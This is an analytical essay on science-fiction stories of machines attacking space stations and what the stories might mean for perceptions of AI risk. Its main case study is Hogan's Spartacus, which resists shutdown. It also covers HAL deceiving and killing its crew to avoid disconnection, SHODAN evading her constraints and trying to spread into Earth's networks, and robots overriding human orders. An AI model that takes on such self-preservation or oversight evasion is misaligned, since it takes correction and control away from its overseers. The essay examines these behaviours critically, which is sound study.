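# Robot attacks on space stations in science fiction, and their effect on how people think about AI risk

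## What the story is and where it came from

Science fiction has a recurring story in which machines attack the people living on a space station. In the usual version, people depend on machines to run or defend the station, then lose control of them because of a fault, a badly worded order or a decision the machines make themselves. The machines attack, and the survivors cannot walk away, so they try to reach something that will end the fight, such as a power switch, the computer's core or a ship they can leave on.

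Writers use the words for these machines loosely. A robot in science fiction is usually a manufactured, mobile machine, most often roughly human in form, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry. An autonomous robot chooses its actions without a human operator. An artificial intelligence (AI) is the computer system that makes those choices. It may sit inside a single robot, or it may have no body and run a station's doors, air supply and repair machines. A walker is a large machine that moves on legs, and it need not be a robot. Martians drive the tripods in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, and human pilots usually operate the giant battle robots of Japanese animation. A swarm is a mass of simple machines that attack together, so destroying some does not stop the rest.

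A sealed habitat is a station, base or colony whose people depend on machinery for air, heat and a way out. Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for a machine can no longer correct it or switch it off. This can happen early in a sealed habitat, because switching off the machine may also cut off the air.

Stories about robot attacks on space stations do not seem to be a recognised genre or to have their own body of scholarship, though critics have studied their parts. Gary Westfahl, for instance, has written a book on the space station in science fiction and compiled a bibliography of such stories from 1869 to 1993. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Space Stations* entry, which lists both, describes stations as stopping-off places, weapons platforms and observation posts, and has no category for stations under robot attack. One entry's omission is weak evidence, but it fits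 the history, in which three older kinds of story, the robot revolt, the siege and the space-station story, gradually came together. The revolt and the siege, which were combined almost from the beginning, belong to a wider class, the machine-threat story, in which machines acting without human direction endanger people.

### The island factory

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in Czech in 1920, and an English version followed in 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning compulsory labour. It is set on an island where a company makes artificial workers by a secret formula. The robots are made of flesh rather than metal, so a modern reader would call them androids. The factory mixes their flesh in a trough, enough for a thousand robots at a time, and spins their nerves on a mill.

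The company sells the robots on price. A robot costs $150 including clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp, treat it as a breakdown and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena Glory, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots and later marries the general manager, Domin, thinks it is the first sign of a soul.

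Ten years later, American workers have smashed robots, people have given robots guns to use against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Human births have stopped. Universities petition for a limit on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more robots.

The siege that follows already has most of the later plot in it. The managers have heard nothing from outside for a week, and when the mail boat arrives exactly on time they take this as proof that the revolt has failed. The boat carries only leaflets, which order robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work. Robots have already boarded the gunboat that Domin had bought for escape. They surround the house and stand in silence. Inside, the chief engineer runs a cable to the garden railing and electrifies it at 1,200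 volts. As long as a table lamp burns, the defenders know that people still hold the power works.

The humans could have bargained with the inventor's manuscript, which the robots need to make more robots, but Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory. The business manager, Busman, runs out with half a billion in banknotes and checks to buy the robots off, and dies on the electrified railing. After the lamp goes out, the robots break in and kill everyone except Alquist, the builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. A year later the robots are dying out, and they beg him for a formula he never knew. The ending is hopeful only because two of the more human robots are found to have come to love each other.

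While they wait for the attack, the besieged men argue about its cause. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, confesses that at Helena's request he secretly changed a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more like people. Busman replies that this amounts to one altered robot in a million and hardly matters. He says the number of robots doomed them, and that the managers never really chose that number: "It's the demand that controls the output." Gall also blames Europe for teaching robots to fight, and Alquist blames everyone who made them for profit or progress.

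The play mostly supports Gall's confession, since Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the robots he altered. Helena had saved Radius from the stamping mill. But Busman is also partly right, because a few hundred ringleaders could have done little if customers had not already bought robots by the million and armed them. The managers have already lost control by the time the house is under siege, and it is hard to say when they could last have regained it.

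*R.U.R.* also gave a lasting form to the uprising narrative, the idea that machines will become more powerful than people and turn on them. But there is reason to doubt that the play was an early forecast about AI. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes it as a comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. The text supports this reading, since the robots issue a manifesto, form a central committee and despise their masters for giving orders and doing no work.

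### The revolt moves into space

E. E. Smith's *Robot Nemesis*, published in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in 1939, moved the conflict into space. It begins after a failed revolt in which robots nearly wiped out humanity before a Russian inventor destroyed almost all of them with sound waves. About five hundred surviving robots gather in a mountain valley, agree that they do not know enough to win, and build ten specialised machines called Thinkers to plan for them. The First Thinker concludes: "Humanity, being a menace to our existence, must be annihilated." Earth's space fleet would crush any open attack, so the robots decide to get rid of the fleet first.

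The robots tunnel under the launch field and aim beams at the crew of one warship, the *Dresden*. The beams cut the men's nerves and connect them to the Thinkers, who then control the bodies from a distance. This lets 410 robots board the ship while it looks normal from outside. Their main weapon is a forged order, apparently from the admiral in chief, that gives the whole fleet a course for its war manoeuvres leading into the sun.

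Smith gives enough figures to check this. Under the order, every ship accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared for one hour, 42 minutes and 35 seconds, reaching about 60 kilometres per second. A ship that leaves Earth keeps the planet's sideways motion around the sun, roughly 30 kilometres per second, and without that motion it would fall straight in. If the ships use part of their 60 kilometres per second to cancel the sideways motion, they have about 52 or 53 left to carry them toward the sun. The fleet's navigator reports very nearly 53, with a sideways speed of 1.3 centimetres per second, so Smith evidently did the calculation.

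Ferdinand Stone, a physicist who has secretly studied the robots for twenty years, works it out with a slide rule. When the flagship tries to warn other fleets, the robots broadcast a signal that leaves the crews unable to think. Stone has a screen that blocks it, and his technicians fit the same protection to eleven lifeboats. Each lifeboat frees one more battleship, and the twelve ships together destroy the *Dresden*. The fleet then has to accelerate for days at three times Earth's gravity to miss the sun, and many of the men the signal had damaged die under the strain.

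In *Robot Nemesis*, Smith added a new way for machines to kill. His robots take control of messages and navigation, which a crew in space has to trust, and then let gravity kill the crew. Nobody in the story lives on a station, and the robots don't besiege anyone. Čapek's defenders have only a railing and a lamp, but Smith also gave his humans a technical remedy and one expert who had prepared it.

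The story was unusual for its time. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, magazine writers of the late 1930s were turning towards sympathetic robots. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938) a man marries a mechanical woman, and Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939) argues against the Frankenstein view of artificial beings. Stories became darker after 1945, when the atom bomb made technology in general look suspect, and most robot stories of the 1950s involve some kind of conflict. The fear then eased until the 1980s, when killer robots returned, chiefly in films such as *The Terminator* (1984). At least the postwar change seems to have followed a real event, so any study of whether fiction shapes public fear should also consider the reverse.

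### From the brick moon to the space colony

The space station had a separate and mostly peaceful history. It starts with Edward Everett Hale's "The Brick Moon", which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in 1869. (Hale, writing thirty years later, remembered the dates as 1870 and 1871.) In Hale's *The Brick Moon, and Other Stories*, the characters plan to help sailors find their longitude by using two enormous flywheels to throw a hollow brick sphere, two hundred feet across, into a visible orbit. The builders and their families move into its chambers for the winter because these are warmer and drier than the log cabins. Then the ground gives way by about six inches, and the sphere slides onto the spinning wheels, which launch it with everyone inside.

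The first space station in fiction therefore results from an accident with a powerful but mindless machine. The passengers do well enough. When the narrator finds the moon again, he can make out thirty-seven people in a line, making short and long leaps, according to EBSCO's *The Brick Moon*.

Other writers worked out the engineering. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, in a story finished in 1920, described greenhouses in orbit and a station that spins to imitate gravity. George O. Smith began his Venus Equilateral stories, about a crewed station that relays messages between planets, in 1942. But station stories became common only after 1949, when Willy Ley published *The Conquest of Space*, a popular-science book with paintings by Chesley Bonestell. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats that book as the turning point. In the 1950s the station was usually a stop on a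 longer journey, as it still is in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

At the height of the Cold War, both fiction and non-fiction often stressed a space station's value to the West as an observation post, according to NOVA, the American public-television science series. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that stations appear less often than one might expect as a threat able to strike any point on Earth. When they do, the danger usually comes from the owners of the weapons, and the machinery obeys them.

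The next change came in 1977, when the Princeton physicist Gerard K. O'Neill published *The High Frontier*, which argued for building space colonies large enough for people to spend their whole lives in. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Space Habitats* entry credits the book with starting a boom in fiction about such places, but *Five Fictional Space Colonies From the Post Disco Era* (2021) holds that the idea caught on much more with the mainstream media than with science-fiction writers. The encyclopedia names a dozen or so novels and series from the following years, which shows that writers took notice but doesn't quite settle how large the boom was. The idea was older than O'Neill's book. He said he had known of no relevant earlier fiction, but *From the Brick Moon to Island One*, by the novelist Stephen Baxter (2019), traces space colonies back to nineteenth-century stories and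 finds ideas passing between the fiction and the science.

In older fiction, writers who wanted to cut a small society off from the world and see what happened put it on an island. After O'Neill, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes, they used the space habitat instead, and within about ten years it had gone from a brave new world to a trap. Čapek's besieged managers were also on an island. In a habitat, they would not even have had open air outside the house, and they would have needed the power works they were so anxious about to keep breathing. James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) combined the robot attack with the habitat within two years of O'Neill's book.

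### What different kinds of evidence can answer

This history does not show that the stories change what anyone thinks about real AI. A close reading of one work can show how its author imagined people losing control of a machine and what it would take to get control back. Judging whether that work is typical requires counting how often its ideas appear across hundreds of books and films. Surveys can show whether people who worry about AI also know or mention these stories, but a single survey cannot show whether the stories caused the worry or worried people sought them out.

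Experiments give better evidence about causes. Researchers can test framing by describing the same thing in different words to see whether people's answers change. They can test priming by bringing something, such as a film robot, to mind before asking a question. They can also study a political case, the effects of campaigners calling autonomous weapons "killer robots". These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

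The last kind of evidence comes from tests on language models. Developers first train these models to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and the text includes stories about hostile AI. The tests can show whether those stories make misalignment more likely, meaning behaviour that goes against what the makers or users intend.

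## A novel that stages the whole conflict as an experiment

Unlike the revolt in Čapek's factory, which nobody there wants, the one in James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is arranged by the people in charge. They stage it aboard a space station to find out whether they could stop a revolt on Earth. The novel is the fullest example of the robot attack on a sealed habitat, partly because the planners set out in advance each step they expect in the fight and the point at which they will admit defeat.

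Hogan acknowledged a debt to Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher. Minsky also advised Stanley Kubrick on whether a talking computer was plausible for *2001*, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minsky, Marvin* entry. Yukinobu Hoshino adapted the novel into a manga, which PaperBackSwap's *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow* page credits to both Hogan and Hoshino. ValoreBooks dates the manga to 2006.

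### An upgrade nobody can vouch for

The story is set in 2028, when a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world's business. A proposed upgrade would add an artificial intelligence and give the network unprecedented independence, according to the publisher's summary in the 2015 reissue, Hogan's *Cyber Rogues*. Officials are keeping quiet about trouble TITAN has already caused at Reinhold, on the Moon. The Supreme Council in Geneva, which is responsible for the network, fears it has put a lunatic in charge of the planet.

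Raymond Dyer, who leads a computing group at a New York university, and his colleagues already assume, as their worst case, that TITAN could develop a drive to survive. They want to know what it could do if people then tried to switch it off. They can't test this on Earth, because TITAN runs the planet and they would have no second chance if the test failed. So Dyer proposes taking over one of the giant space colonies under construction and having a more advanced system run all of it, from the farms to the trains.

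In the Baen Books edition, Dyer's superior, Hoestler, points out that they might wait years for the machine to develop a survival drive, and that if it never did, that would prove nothing about TITAN. Dyer proposes building the drive in from the start and then attacking the machine, so that everything people fear will already have happened and they can find out who wins. If the machine cannot stop people from shutting it down, the upgrade can go ahead. If it finds a way to make what Hogan calls an "unpullable plug", the risk is too great.

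The officials name the station Janus, after the god with two faces, because a more powerful TITAN could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to humanity. They name the computer Spartacus, after the slave who led a rebellion against Rome. Melvin Krantz, who coordinates the project, sees Janus as a model of a future in which machines are the slaves. The computer's name shows that Hogan's officials anticipated a revolt, which Čapek's managers did not.

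### The station and its garrison

Janus is a wheel 8,000 feet across, or about a mile and a half, according to the training lectures in the Baen Books edition. It turns 0.82 times a minute, which gives roughly nine-tenths of Earth's gravity at ground level. Six spokes, each 200 feet thick, run from the rim to a hub 1,500 feet in diameter. The rim contains a valley about 4.6 miles around, with a small city called Downtown, two suburbs, Paris and Berlin, and farms, orchards and a hilly park.

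Two industrial spheres, Pittsburgh and Detroit, sit below the hub on an axle that does not turn. Pittsburgh extracts metal from lunar rock, and Detroit makes the metal into machines, circuits and building parts with no workers. Each sphere has a dish that collects solar power. Detroit also houses the station's power-distribution system and a standby fusion reactor.

Janus is dangerous because Spartacus will control the life support, the power and the transport. Bullets are not much of a danger. The experts tell the recruits that even a hole three feet across would take almost twenty hours to let out half the air, though Hogan's own dimensions suggest several weeks.

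The colony has room for ten thousand people. In the Baen Books text, Krantz tells Dyer that he plans a garrison of about five thousand, all volunteers from the American armed forces, with up to a hundred civilian specialists and some psychologists, sociologists and reporters to watch how the humans behave. General Mark Linsay, who commands the garrison, wants soldiers because they can keep a secret and because he won't use unsuspecting colonists as guinea pigs. Congress hears only that the station needs design changes. The people on Janus therefore know the risk and have agreed to it, but everyone who depends on TITAN has no idea that the experts are worried. In the same edition, one official defends this secrecy as a way to avoid needless alarm.

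### Giving the machine something to protect

Dyer's colleague Kim leads the group that writes the instinct. In the Baen Books edition, she tests it on a computer that has two sets of tasks, one with higher priority than the other. Her program has an instinct to do the low-priority tasks, which an ordinary computer would fit in when it could after the important work. Whenever one of these tasks requests computer time and doesn't get it, the instinct grows stronger, and the program can extend its own code to find a way to satisfy it.

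After twenty hours without interference, the machine has reversed its priorities and has not run its main task for over an hour. Dyer types a command telling the machine to stop what it is doing and return to that task, but neither this nor the built-in override commands work. Kim can still switch the machine off, and Dyer concludes that people are in charge as long as they can do so.

The method for Janus is similar. People will switch off key parts of Spartacus and then switch them on again, since a machine that stays off cannot think about what happened to it. Its programming will make each interruption uncomfortable. Hogan compares Spartacus to a dog with an itch, which tries one thing after another until the itch goes away. The interruptions stand for ordinary events on Earth, such as power cuts, that a machine with a survival drive might take for threats.

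Kim is no longer sure she likes the idea. She asks why they should go out of their way "to create an enemy" and then supply it with bombs. Dyer says that they won't know what such a machine can do unless they try. She stays with the project anyway, and Dyer suspects this is partly because of him.

### What the repair drones can do

Spartacus can worry, but it can't do any harm without a means of acting, so the planners give it drones. Before anyone leaves for Janus, a scientist named Fred Hayes shows his colleagues what the drones can do, in a long comic scene in the Baen Books edition. He sets up a small machine to make clutch parts, supervised by a computer on another bench, and invites everyone to try to stop the machine.

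The man he most wants to convince is Frank Wescott, who thinks the whole project is a waste of money because a machine cannot stop you from unplugging it if its power runs through a manual switch. First, another colleague pulls a cartridge out of the circuitry, and the machine stops. A cylinder about six inches across then flies out of a rack on the wall, puts in a new cartridge and returns to the rack.

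Wescott is more devious. He takes out one cartridge, unplugs the line that the supervisor uses to find faults, and then takes out a second cartridge, whose absence the supervisor can't detect. One drone plugs itself into a test socket, another inspects the equipment through its lenses and finds the unplugged line, and a third, shaped like a crab, reconnects it. Wescott throws a cable in the trash, and a drone fits a new one. He heaves out the main motor, and a drone like a small forklift fetches a spare from a shelf. He puts an axe through the data line in the wall, and one drone cuts away the damaged strip while another lays fresh strip behind it. He tries to jam the radio signals, but the supervisor changes frequency faster than he can.

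The drones are specialists, and none could have beaten Wescott on its own. The supervisor beat him by diagnosing each fault and sending the right drones. Wescott wins in the end by disabling the supervisor. This would do no good on a network the size of TITAN, because any of thousands of other processors could take over.

Someone asks whether the drones could become weapons. Dyer says they have to allow for it. He says Hayes's team has built modified drones to destroy the others, and that people can control the modified ones by laser or wire if Spartacus interferes with the radio. Later, over a drink, one of the scientists says a rifle would go straight through a drone, and adds that he wouldn't mind having a guided missile as well.

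### The steps of the fight

Krantz explains the plan to Linsay's officers in a briefing. Spartacus's intelligence depends on ten main processing centres in the rim, the hub and the two factories. Without them, the rest of the system is just dumb electronics. Krantz wants to shut down these centres and leave the simpler functions running, much as a sleeping person goes on breathing. He would consider the result very poor if the shutdown made Janus uninhabitable, because nobody could do the same on Earth.

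The officers' task is to keep cutting power to the centres, and at each step Krantz says what Spartacus would have to understand in order to resist.

- People begin by breaking the power connections through the network's own switches. Spartacus should find other routes. Dyer expects to lose this round badly, because Spartacus can watch every point in the network and try combinations billions of times faster than he can.
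- They then go to the substations. All the power for each centre passes through a single substation with a manual switch, and no rerouting can get around it. To restore the power, Spartacus would have to send drones to build a bypass. It would have understood that its trouble comes from a particular place in the physical world, which Krantz would call a gigantic leap.
- People tear out the bypass, by hand or with their own drones. The drones build it again, and people tear it out again. If Spartacus gets no further than this, the experiment is over and the humans have won.
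- Spartacus may reason that if its drones have to reach a place to repair it, then whatever keeps doing the damage has to reach it too. It would then try to keep people out, and the repair drones would become guards. People would force their way in with the destroyer drones and other weapons.
- If Spartacus attacks, the garrison can shoot back. If that fails, people can cut off all of its solar power with manual switches in Detroit and Downtown. The standby fusion plant would keep the air and emergency services going, through ordinary computers with no connection to Spartacus.

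Every measure up to this point imitates a safeguard that engineers could build into TITAN. If Spartacus gets past them all, Linsay says, people have lost and must accept that no adequate safeguard is possible on Earth. After that the aim is only to save the garrison. Ships standing off the station will destroy the solar dishes with missiles, and will do so automatically if they lose contact with Janus. If this also fails, everyone will leave through the hub, or through the floor of the rim after explosives or some other means have broken up its outer shield.

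### Where the planners' assumptions fail

Krantz is sure that a few thousand people can pull a system apart faster than drones can put it back together. That seems reasonable if the number of drones is fixed, but Detroit's assembly lines can make more. Workers on Janus were making drones there within days of receiving the designs, and used them to finish the station ahead of the military's estimates. Spartacus can replace wrecked drones and build better ones, and its drones never tire, while Krantz's five thousand people have to sleep and can't be replaced. His assumption may hold for the first day of the fight but fail by the end of the month.

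The standby fusion plant is a worse mistake. Krantz tells the officers that it guarantees they will win in the end, and that nothing inside Janus could keep Spartacus running once missiles have hit the solar dishes. But the plant is itself inside Janus, in Detroit, along with two of the ten processing centres and the factory that makes the drones. Only a separate circuit keeps its power from Spartacus. The drones on Hayes's bench had already shown that they could lay a new line, so it is hard to see why they couldn't join the two circuits, but none of the officers asks about this.

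Dyer has a similar blind spot when he promises his colleagues that Janus will be full of safety devices that they know about and Spartacus doesn't. This might work once, but Spartacus monitors the whole network and learns from what people do to it, so each device stops being a secret when they use it.

The strangest assumption is that Spartacus is very unlikely even to form the idea of people as adversaries. Krantz, who is running the test, tells the officers this and is irritated when a colonel keeps asking about an attack, even though Dyer designed the test so that the worst case would be true from the beginning. Krantz has armed the garrison, but he has planned much of the experiment as if preparing for the worst case were a formality.

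In the usual summary of what follows, the colonel was right to ask, because the fighting turns into a war. It ends when Spartacus recognises that people are thinking beings who also want to survive, and stops. That is good news about Spartacus, but it doesn't answer Dyer's question of whether people could switch the machine off against its will, because Spartacus chose to stop. Under Linsay's rules, the humans would still have lost if they had already used up every safeguard that would work on Earth.

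### What the test could show about Earth

Janus is a better experiment than it first looks. Dyer separates whether a machine would resist from whether it could, and tests only the second. Linsay defines losing before the fight begins, so nobody can change the definition afterwards. Krantz is right not to count a shutdown as a win if it also cuts off the inhabitants' air.

Linsay goes too far, though, when he says that people who can hold Spartacus at some step could hold an equivalent system at the same step on Earth. On Janus, the garrison has trained for months, knows the attack is coming, and has missile ships waiting outside, while Spartacus starts with no experience of being threatened. On Earth, somebody would first have to notice that TITAN had changed, and then persuade everyone who relied on it to give it up. In other ways the humans are worse off on Janus. They cannot walk away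 from the station, and Spartacus has an automatic factory, more advanced than almost anything on Earth, close to everyone it might fight. Nobody at the briefing tries to work out which differences matter more.

The planners would also learn more from a human defeat than from a human victory. If Spartacus found a way to stop people from switching it off, the planners would know that a machine could do so, and one case would be enough to make them hesitate over TITAN. If people won, the planners would know only that one machine had failed, on one attempt, after one course of training, and TITAN would be bigger and have much longer to learn.

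The built-in survival instinct makes the result even harder to interpret. The test cannot show how likely TITAN is to develop such an instinct, and Dyer never says that it can. But the result also depends on how strong Kim's group happened to make the instinct in Spartacus. One that arose by accident might be weaker, or might take a form that nobody thought of. And since the planners repeatedly attack Spartacus, which teaches it to defend itself, they could end up measuring how well they had taught it.

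They could have learned more by running a second system on Janus with the same drones and no survival instinct. A lieutenant at the briefing nearly makes this point when he says that any well-designed network will treat a dead processor as a fault and work around it. Krantz replies that Spartacus will go further and try to bring the processor back. But the supervisor on Hayes's bench did that too, with cartridges, cables and a motor, and it was only doing repairs, because Hayes had given it no wish to survive.

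## How the machines escape control in the stories

Hogan's planners wanted Spartacus to resist them, so they programmed it to protect itself. In most machine-threat stories nobody wants a fight, so the author has to explain how one starts. Someone may remove a safeguard, give the machine contradictory orders, or give it an order that it takes further than anyone intended. In war stories the weapons may redesign themselves or keep fighting after their builders are dead.

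### Someone removes a safeguard

*System Shock*, a 1994 computer game by the studio Looking Glass, takes place in 2072 on Citadel Station, which orbits Saturn. A company called TriOptimum owns the station, and an AI named SHODAN runs it. The player is a hacker whom the company has caught breaking into its files. Edward Diego, an executive, offers to drop the charges and provide a military-grade brain implant if the hacker secretly alters SHODAN. Diego wants to steal an experimental virus and sell it as a weapon, and he needs an AI that will hide the records.

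Accounts differ on what the hacker removed from SHODAN. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Girl Who Wanted To Be God* (2009), an essay about the character, he removes her ethical constraints. On Fandom's *System Shock* page, which is fan-written and includes a dated timeline, he removes her security subroutines, and she then gets around the ethical ones herself on 9 September. In both accounts, Diego expects to control SHODAN, and for a while he seems to.

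In the Fandom timeline, the trouble begins with faults that seem unrelated. A security robot malfunctions on the flight deck, access codes change at random, biological contamination starts to leak, and all the environmental suits end up on the storage level. The crew can't find a common cause because SHODAN has locked them out of the station's programs, where they would have to look. TriOptimum has sent an investigator, Bianca Schuler, but Diego can now use SHODAN to erase the evidence against him.

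In October people try to leave or fight back, and SHODAN uses the equipment she controls against them. Some executives detach one of the station's garden pods to escape in, and she turns off its life support. The station's guns destroy a shuttle bringing security forces, and two days pass before anyone discovers that she signalled the guns milliseconds before they fired. Don Travers, who runs flight-deck maintenance, goes to disconnect the local processors by hand, and a maintenance robot stops him. Schuler heads for the bridge with a chip that would paralyse SHODAN at least for a time, and ends up in a cell there.

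The hacker has been in a coma since his implant surgery. When he wakes on 6 November, nearly everyone is dead or has become one of SHODAN's mutants or cyborgs. The designers put nobody on the station for him to talk to, so he works out what happened from the logs and messages of the dead.

Stopping SHODAN takes the whole game, because she always has another plan. She is charging the mining laser to attack Earth, and the hacker destroys it by firing it into the station's shields. He ejects the pod where she is growing the virus, then blows up four antennas to stop her copying herself into Earth's networks. Before he can destroy the station, he has to smash the computer nodes on six levels, because she is using their processing power to keep changing the authorisation code. At the end he installs Schuler's chip and fights SHODAN inside the computer network. The chip and the laser plan both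 came from people on the station who had worked out what to do but couldn't reach the places where they needed to do it.

According to Fandom, the designers originally wanted the hacking scenes to let the player restore SHODAN's ethical constraints, but the publisher thought this was too complicated. The 2023 remake ends with the player restoring them, and SHODAN becomes docile again. This ending makes sense only if the missing constraints were all that was wrong with her.

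Critics disagree about whether SHODAN, the AI in *System Shock*, is insane. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the game says she is. Greg LoPiccolo, who worked on her voice, seems to have thought so too, since he kept adding glitches until she sounded completely out of her mind. A Rock Paper Shotgun essay argues that she is sane. In its reading, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was the victim of a malfunction, whereas SHODAN considered what she was without her ethical blocks and decided she wanted to be that way.

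The writing mostly supports the essay. In a log from the remake, reproduced on BreezeWiki's *Discovery* page, SHODAN is pleased by Diego's contempt for mankind and thinks his virus could be much better. Diego wanted to profit from death, but she plans to use the virus to create new life and has the patience to do it.

The hacker's alteration explains why SHODAN was able to attack the crew, but not why she wanted to. Her vanity and contempt have to explain that. Doug Church, who led the design, did not think much of the plot. A history of the game, also titled *System Shock* (2021), quotes him doubting that it would have sold as a novel. It also notes that in late 1992 a Texas studio began another game about the last human survivor on a besieged space station, with a malevolent intelligence behind the attack. That game became *Doom*, and its makers dropped most of the story.

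### Orders that contradict each other

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 runs the *Discovery*, a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. The conflict takes place on the ship, which is a sealed habitat like a space station. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. Bowman and Poole don't know that the ship is following a radio signal from an object someone buried on the Moon millions of years ago. HAL knows but has orders not to tell them.

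Stanley Kubrick strongly hints in the film that the secret causes HAL's breakdown, but he never says so outright. HAL asks Bowman whether he finds anything odd about the mission. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a report about the crew's psychology, and HAL agrees. A moment later it announces that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the part turns out to be sound.

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote alongside the film, explains HAL's malfunction. HAL was designed to process information accurately and without concealment, but the officials in charge of the mission ordered it to keep a secret from the crew. It began to make mistakes under the strain, and it couldn't tell the crew about the conflict without revealing the secret.

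HAL becomes deadly because the crew reacts sensibly to its apparent error. Mission control reports that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL is mistaken. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off life support for the three scientists, and refuses to let Bowman back in. In Clarke's version, HAL takes disconnection to mean death because it has never slept. Killing the crew would also remove the contradiction, since HAL would have nobody left to deceive.

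The people who might have corrected HAL each lacked part of what they needed. Bowman and Poole could see the mistakes but didn't know there was a secret, while officials on Earth knew the secret but treated the false alarm as a technical fault. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock, crossing a few feet of vacuum without a helmet, and pulls out HAL's memory units one at a time until only the automatic functions are running. A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman learns what HAL had known all along.

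In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, no one wants to harm the crew, and at first neither does HAL. Officials could have prevented the killings by telling the two astronauts the mission's real purpose, or by keeping it from HAL as well.

### An order carried out further than anyone meant

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) has no space station, and its robots are almost always soft-spoken. An inventor named Sledge builds these robots, called humanoids, to prevent another terrible war like the one his scientific discovery led to on his home planet. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives their Prime Directive as "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm".

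The humanoids do as he told them. They spread from planet to planet, and when they reach an ordinary small town, they offer their services free and soon replace the police and the bank tellers. They then forbid people to drive, handle sharp tools or do much else that might hurt them. Since unhappiness is also a kind of harm, the humanoids treat anyone who stays unhappy with permanent sedation or brain surgery.

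The humanoids still follow their original orders without malfunctioning, but they apply those orders to more and more of life. Sledge cannot change the orders because, after the war, he distrusted people so much that he protected the central machine, which directs every humanoid, against human interference. Telling a humanoid to stop doesn't work either, since it disobeys any order that it thinks would lead to harm.

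Sledge tries to destroy the central machine with a weapon he built in secret, but he fails, and nobody else stops the humanoids. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and grateful, believing he only imagined inventing them. Williamson relented somewhat in a sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), though according to the Encyclopedia, his editor, John W. Campbell, may have suggested the ending.

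Sledge gave the humanoids three duties that can conflict, and they let protection override obedience every time. The Encyclopedia says they take their mission too literally, which is only partly right, because a literal reading of the directive would include the order to obey. Robert Sheckley's "The Cruel Equations" (1971), which the Encyclopedia cites as a classic story of robot literal-mindedness, is a clearer example. A robot guard keeps a man out of his own camp because he doesn't know the password.

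Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953) is closer to Williamson. The government releases flying machines that learn to recognise and prevent murder. The machines keep widening their definition of murder, first to the killing of animals and eventually to switching off engines. The manufacturers respond with a second kind of flying machine, which hunts the first and can also learn.

### A company that gets what it ordered

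"Oxygen" is a 2017 episode of *Doctor Who*, a British television series about a time traveller called the Doctor. The series' *Oxygen* page credits the script to Jamie Mathieson and describes automated spacesuits that keep people alive but are also trying to kill them. At first, this looks like another case of machines taking an order too far.

In the transcript on TARDIS Guide, the Doctor and his companions answer a distress call from Chasm Forge, a copper-mining station where thirty-six of the forty crew are dead. The station has no air of its own, because the company sells oxygen to its workers inside their suits and automatically expels any other oxygen "to protect market value". People there measure a distance by how many breaths it takes to walk it.

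The suits have received a one-line instruction to deactivate their organic component, which means the wearer. Each suit kills its wearer with an electric shock and then walks around with the corpse inside. These suits pass the instruction to living people's suits by touch. The four survivors were repairing the conveyors, which requires disconnecting their suits from the network, so their suits never received the instruction.

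The survivors assume a hacker is responsible, since somebody has also cut the radio. The Doctor wonders whether the suits have learned to resent carrying people, but the survivors tell him the suits are stupid and have only limited problem-solving ability. The suits can repair a broken lock, but at first they can't follow people into a new section because it isn't on their map.

The Doctor works out the cause from several facts. The last log entry lists the station as unprofitable, and the conveyors have been down. The rescue ship set off before anyone called for help, so he concludes that it must be bringing replacement workers. The company has ordered the suits to get rid of workers who use more oxygen than they are worth, and no hacker or malfunction was involved.

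He leaves the suits' programming alone and wires the survivors' life signs to the reactor's cooling system, so that the station will blow up if they die. He then invites the suits to check the figures. Because the workers would now cost the company more dead than alive, the suits stop and hand over their spare oxygen. The solution is neat, but it requires the suits to understand the company's finances, even though everybody has called them stupid. In *R.U.R.*, Busman's bribe failed because the robots wanted the humans dead.

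Sledge would have been horrified by what his humanoids did with his directive, but the owners of Chasm Forge in "Oxygen" wanted the workers dead. "Oxygen" therefore isn't really a story about an instruction taken too literally. The owners control their machines until the Doctor makes killing the workers more expensive than keeping them alive. The workers never control even the suits they are wearing, and nobody has told them this.

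### Weapons that nobody can call off

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war. The American bloc has moved its governments and industry to a hidden base on the Moon, its last safe place, while a few thousand troops hold out in bunkers on Earth. Then the Americans introduce the claws, small metal spheres with treads and spinning blades that find people by their warmth and cut them up. Automatic factories deep underground behind the Soviet lines build the claws.

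The claws can't distinguish one army from another. American soldiers are safe only because each wears a wrist tab that emits radiation and disables nearby claws, and a soldier who loses his tab becomes a target.

At first, technicians on the Moon design the improvements. Later the claws repair themselves, and people keep well away from the factories because they're too dangerous. Major Hendricks, the central character, notices types of claw he has never seen before and walks on. His men dislike the claws, but twice in the opening pages somebody says that if their side hadn't invented them, the Russians would have.

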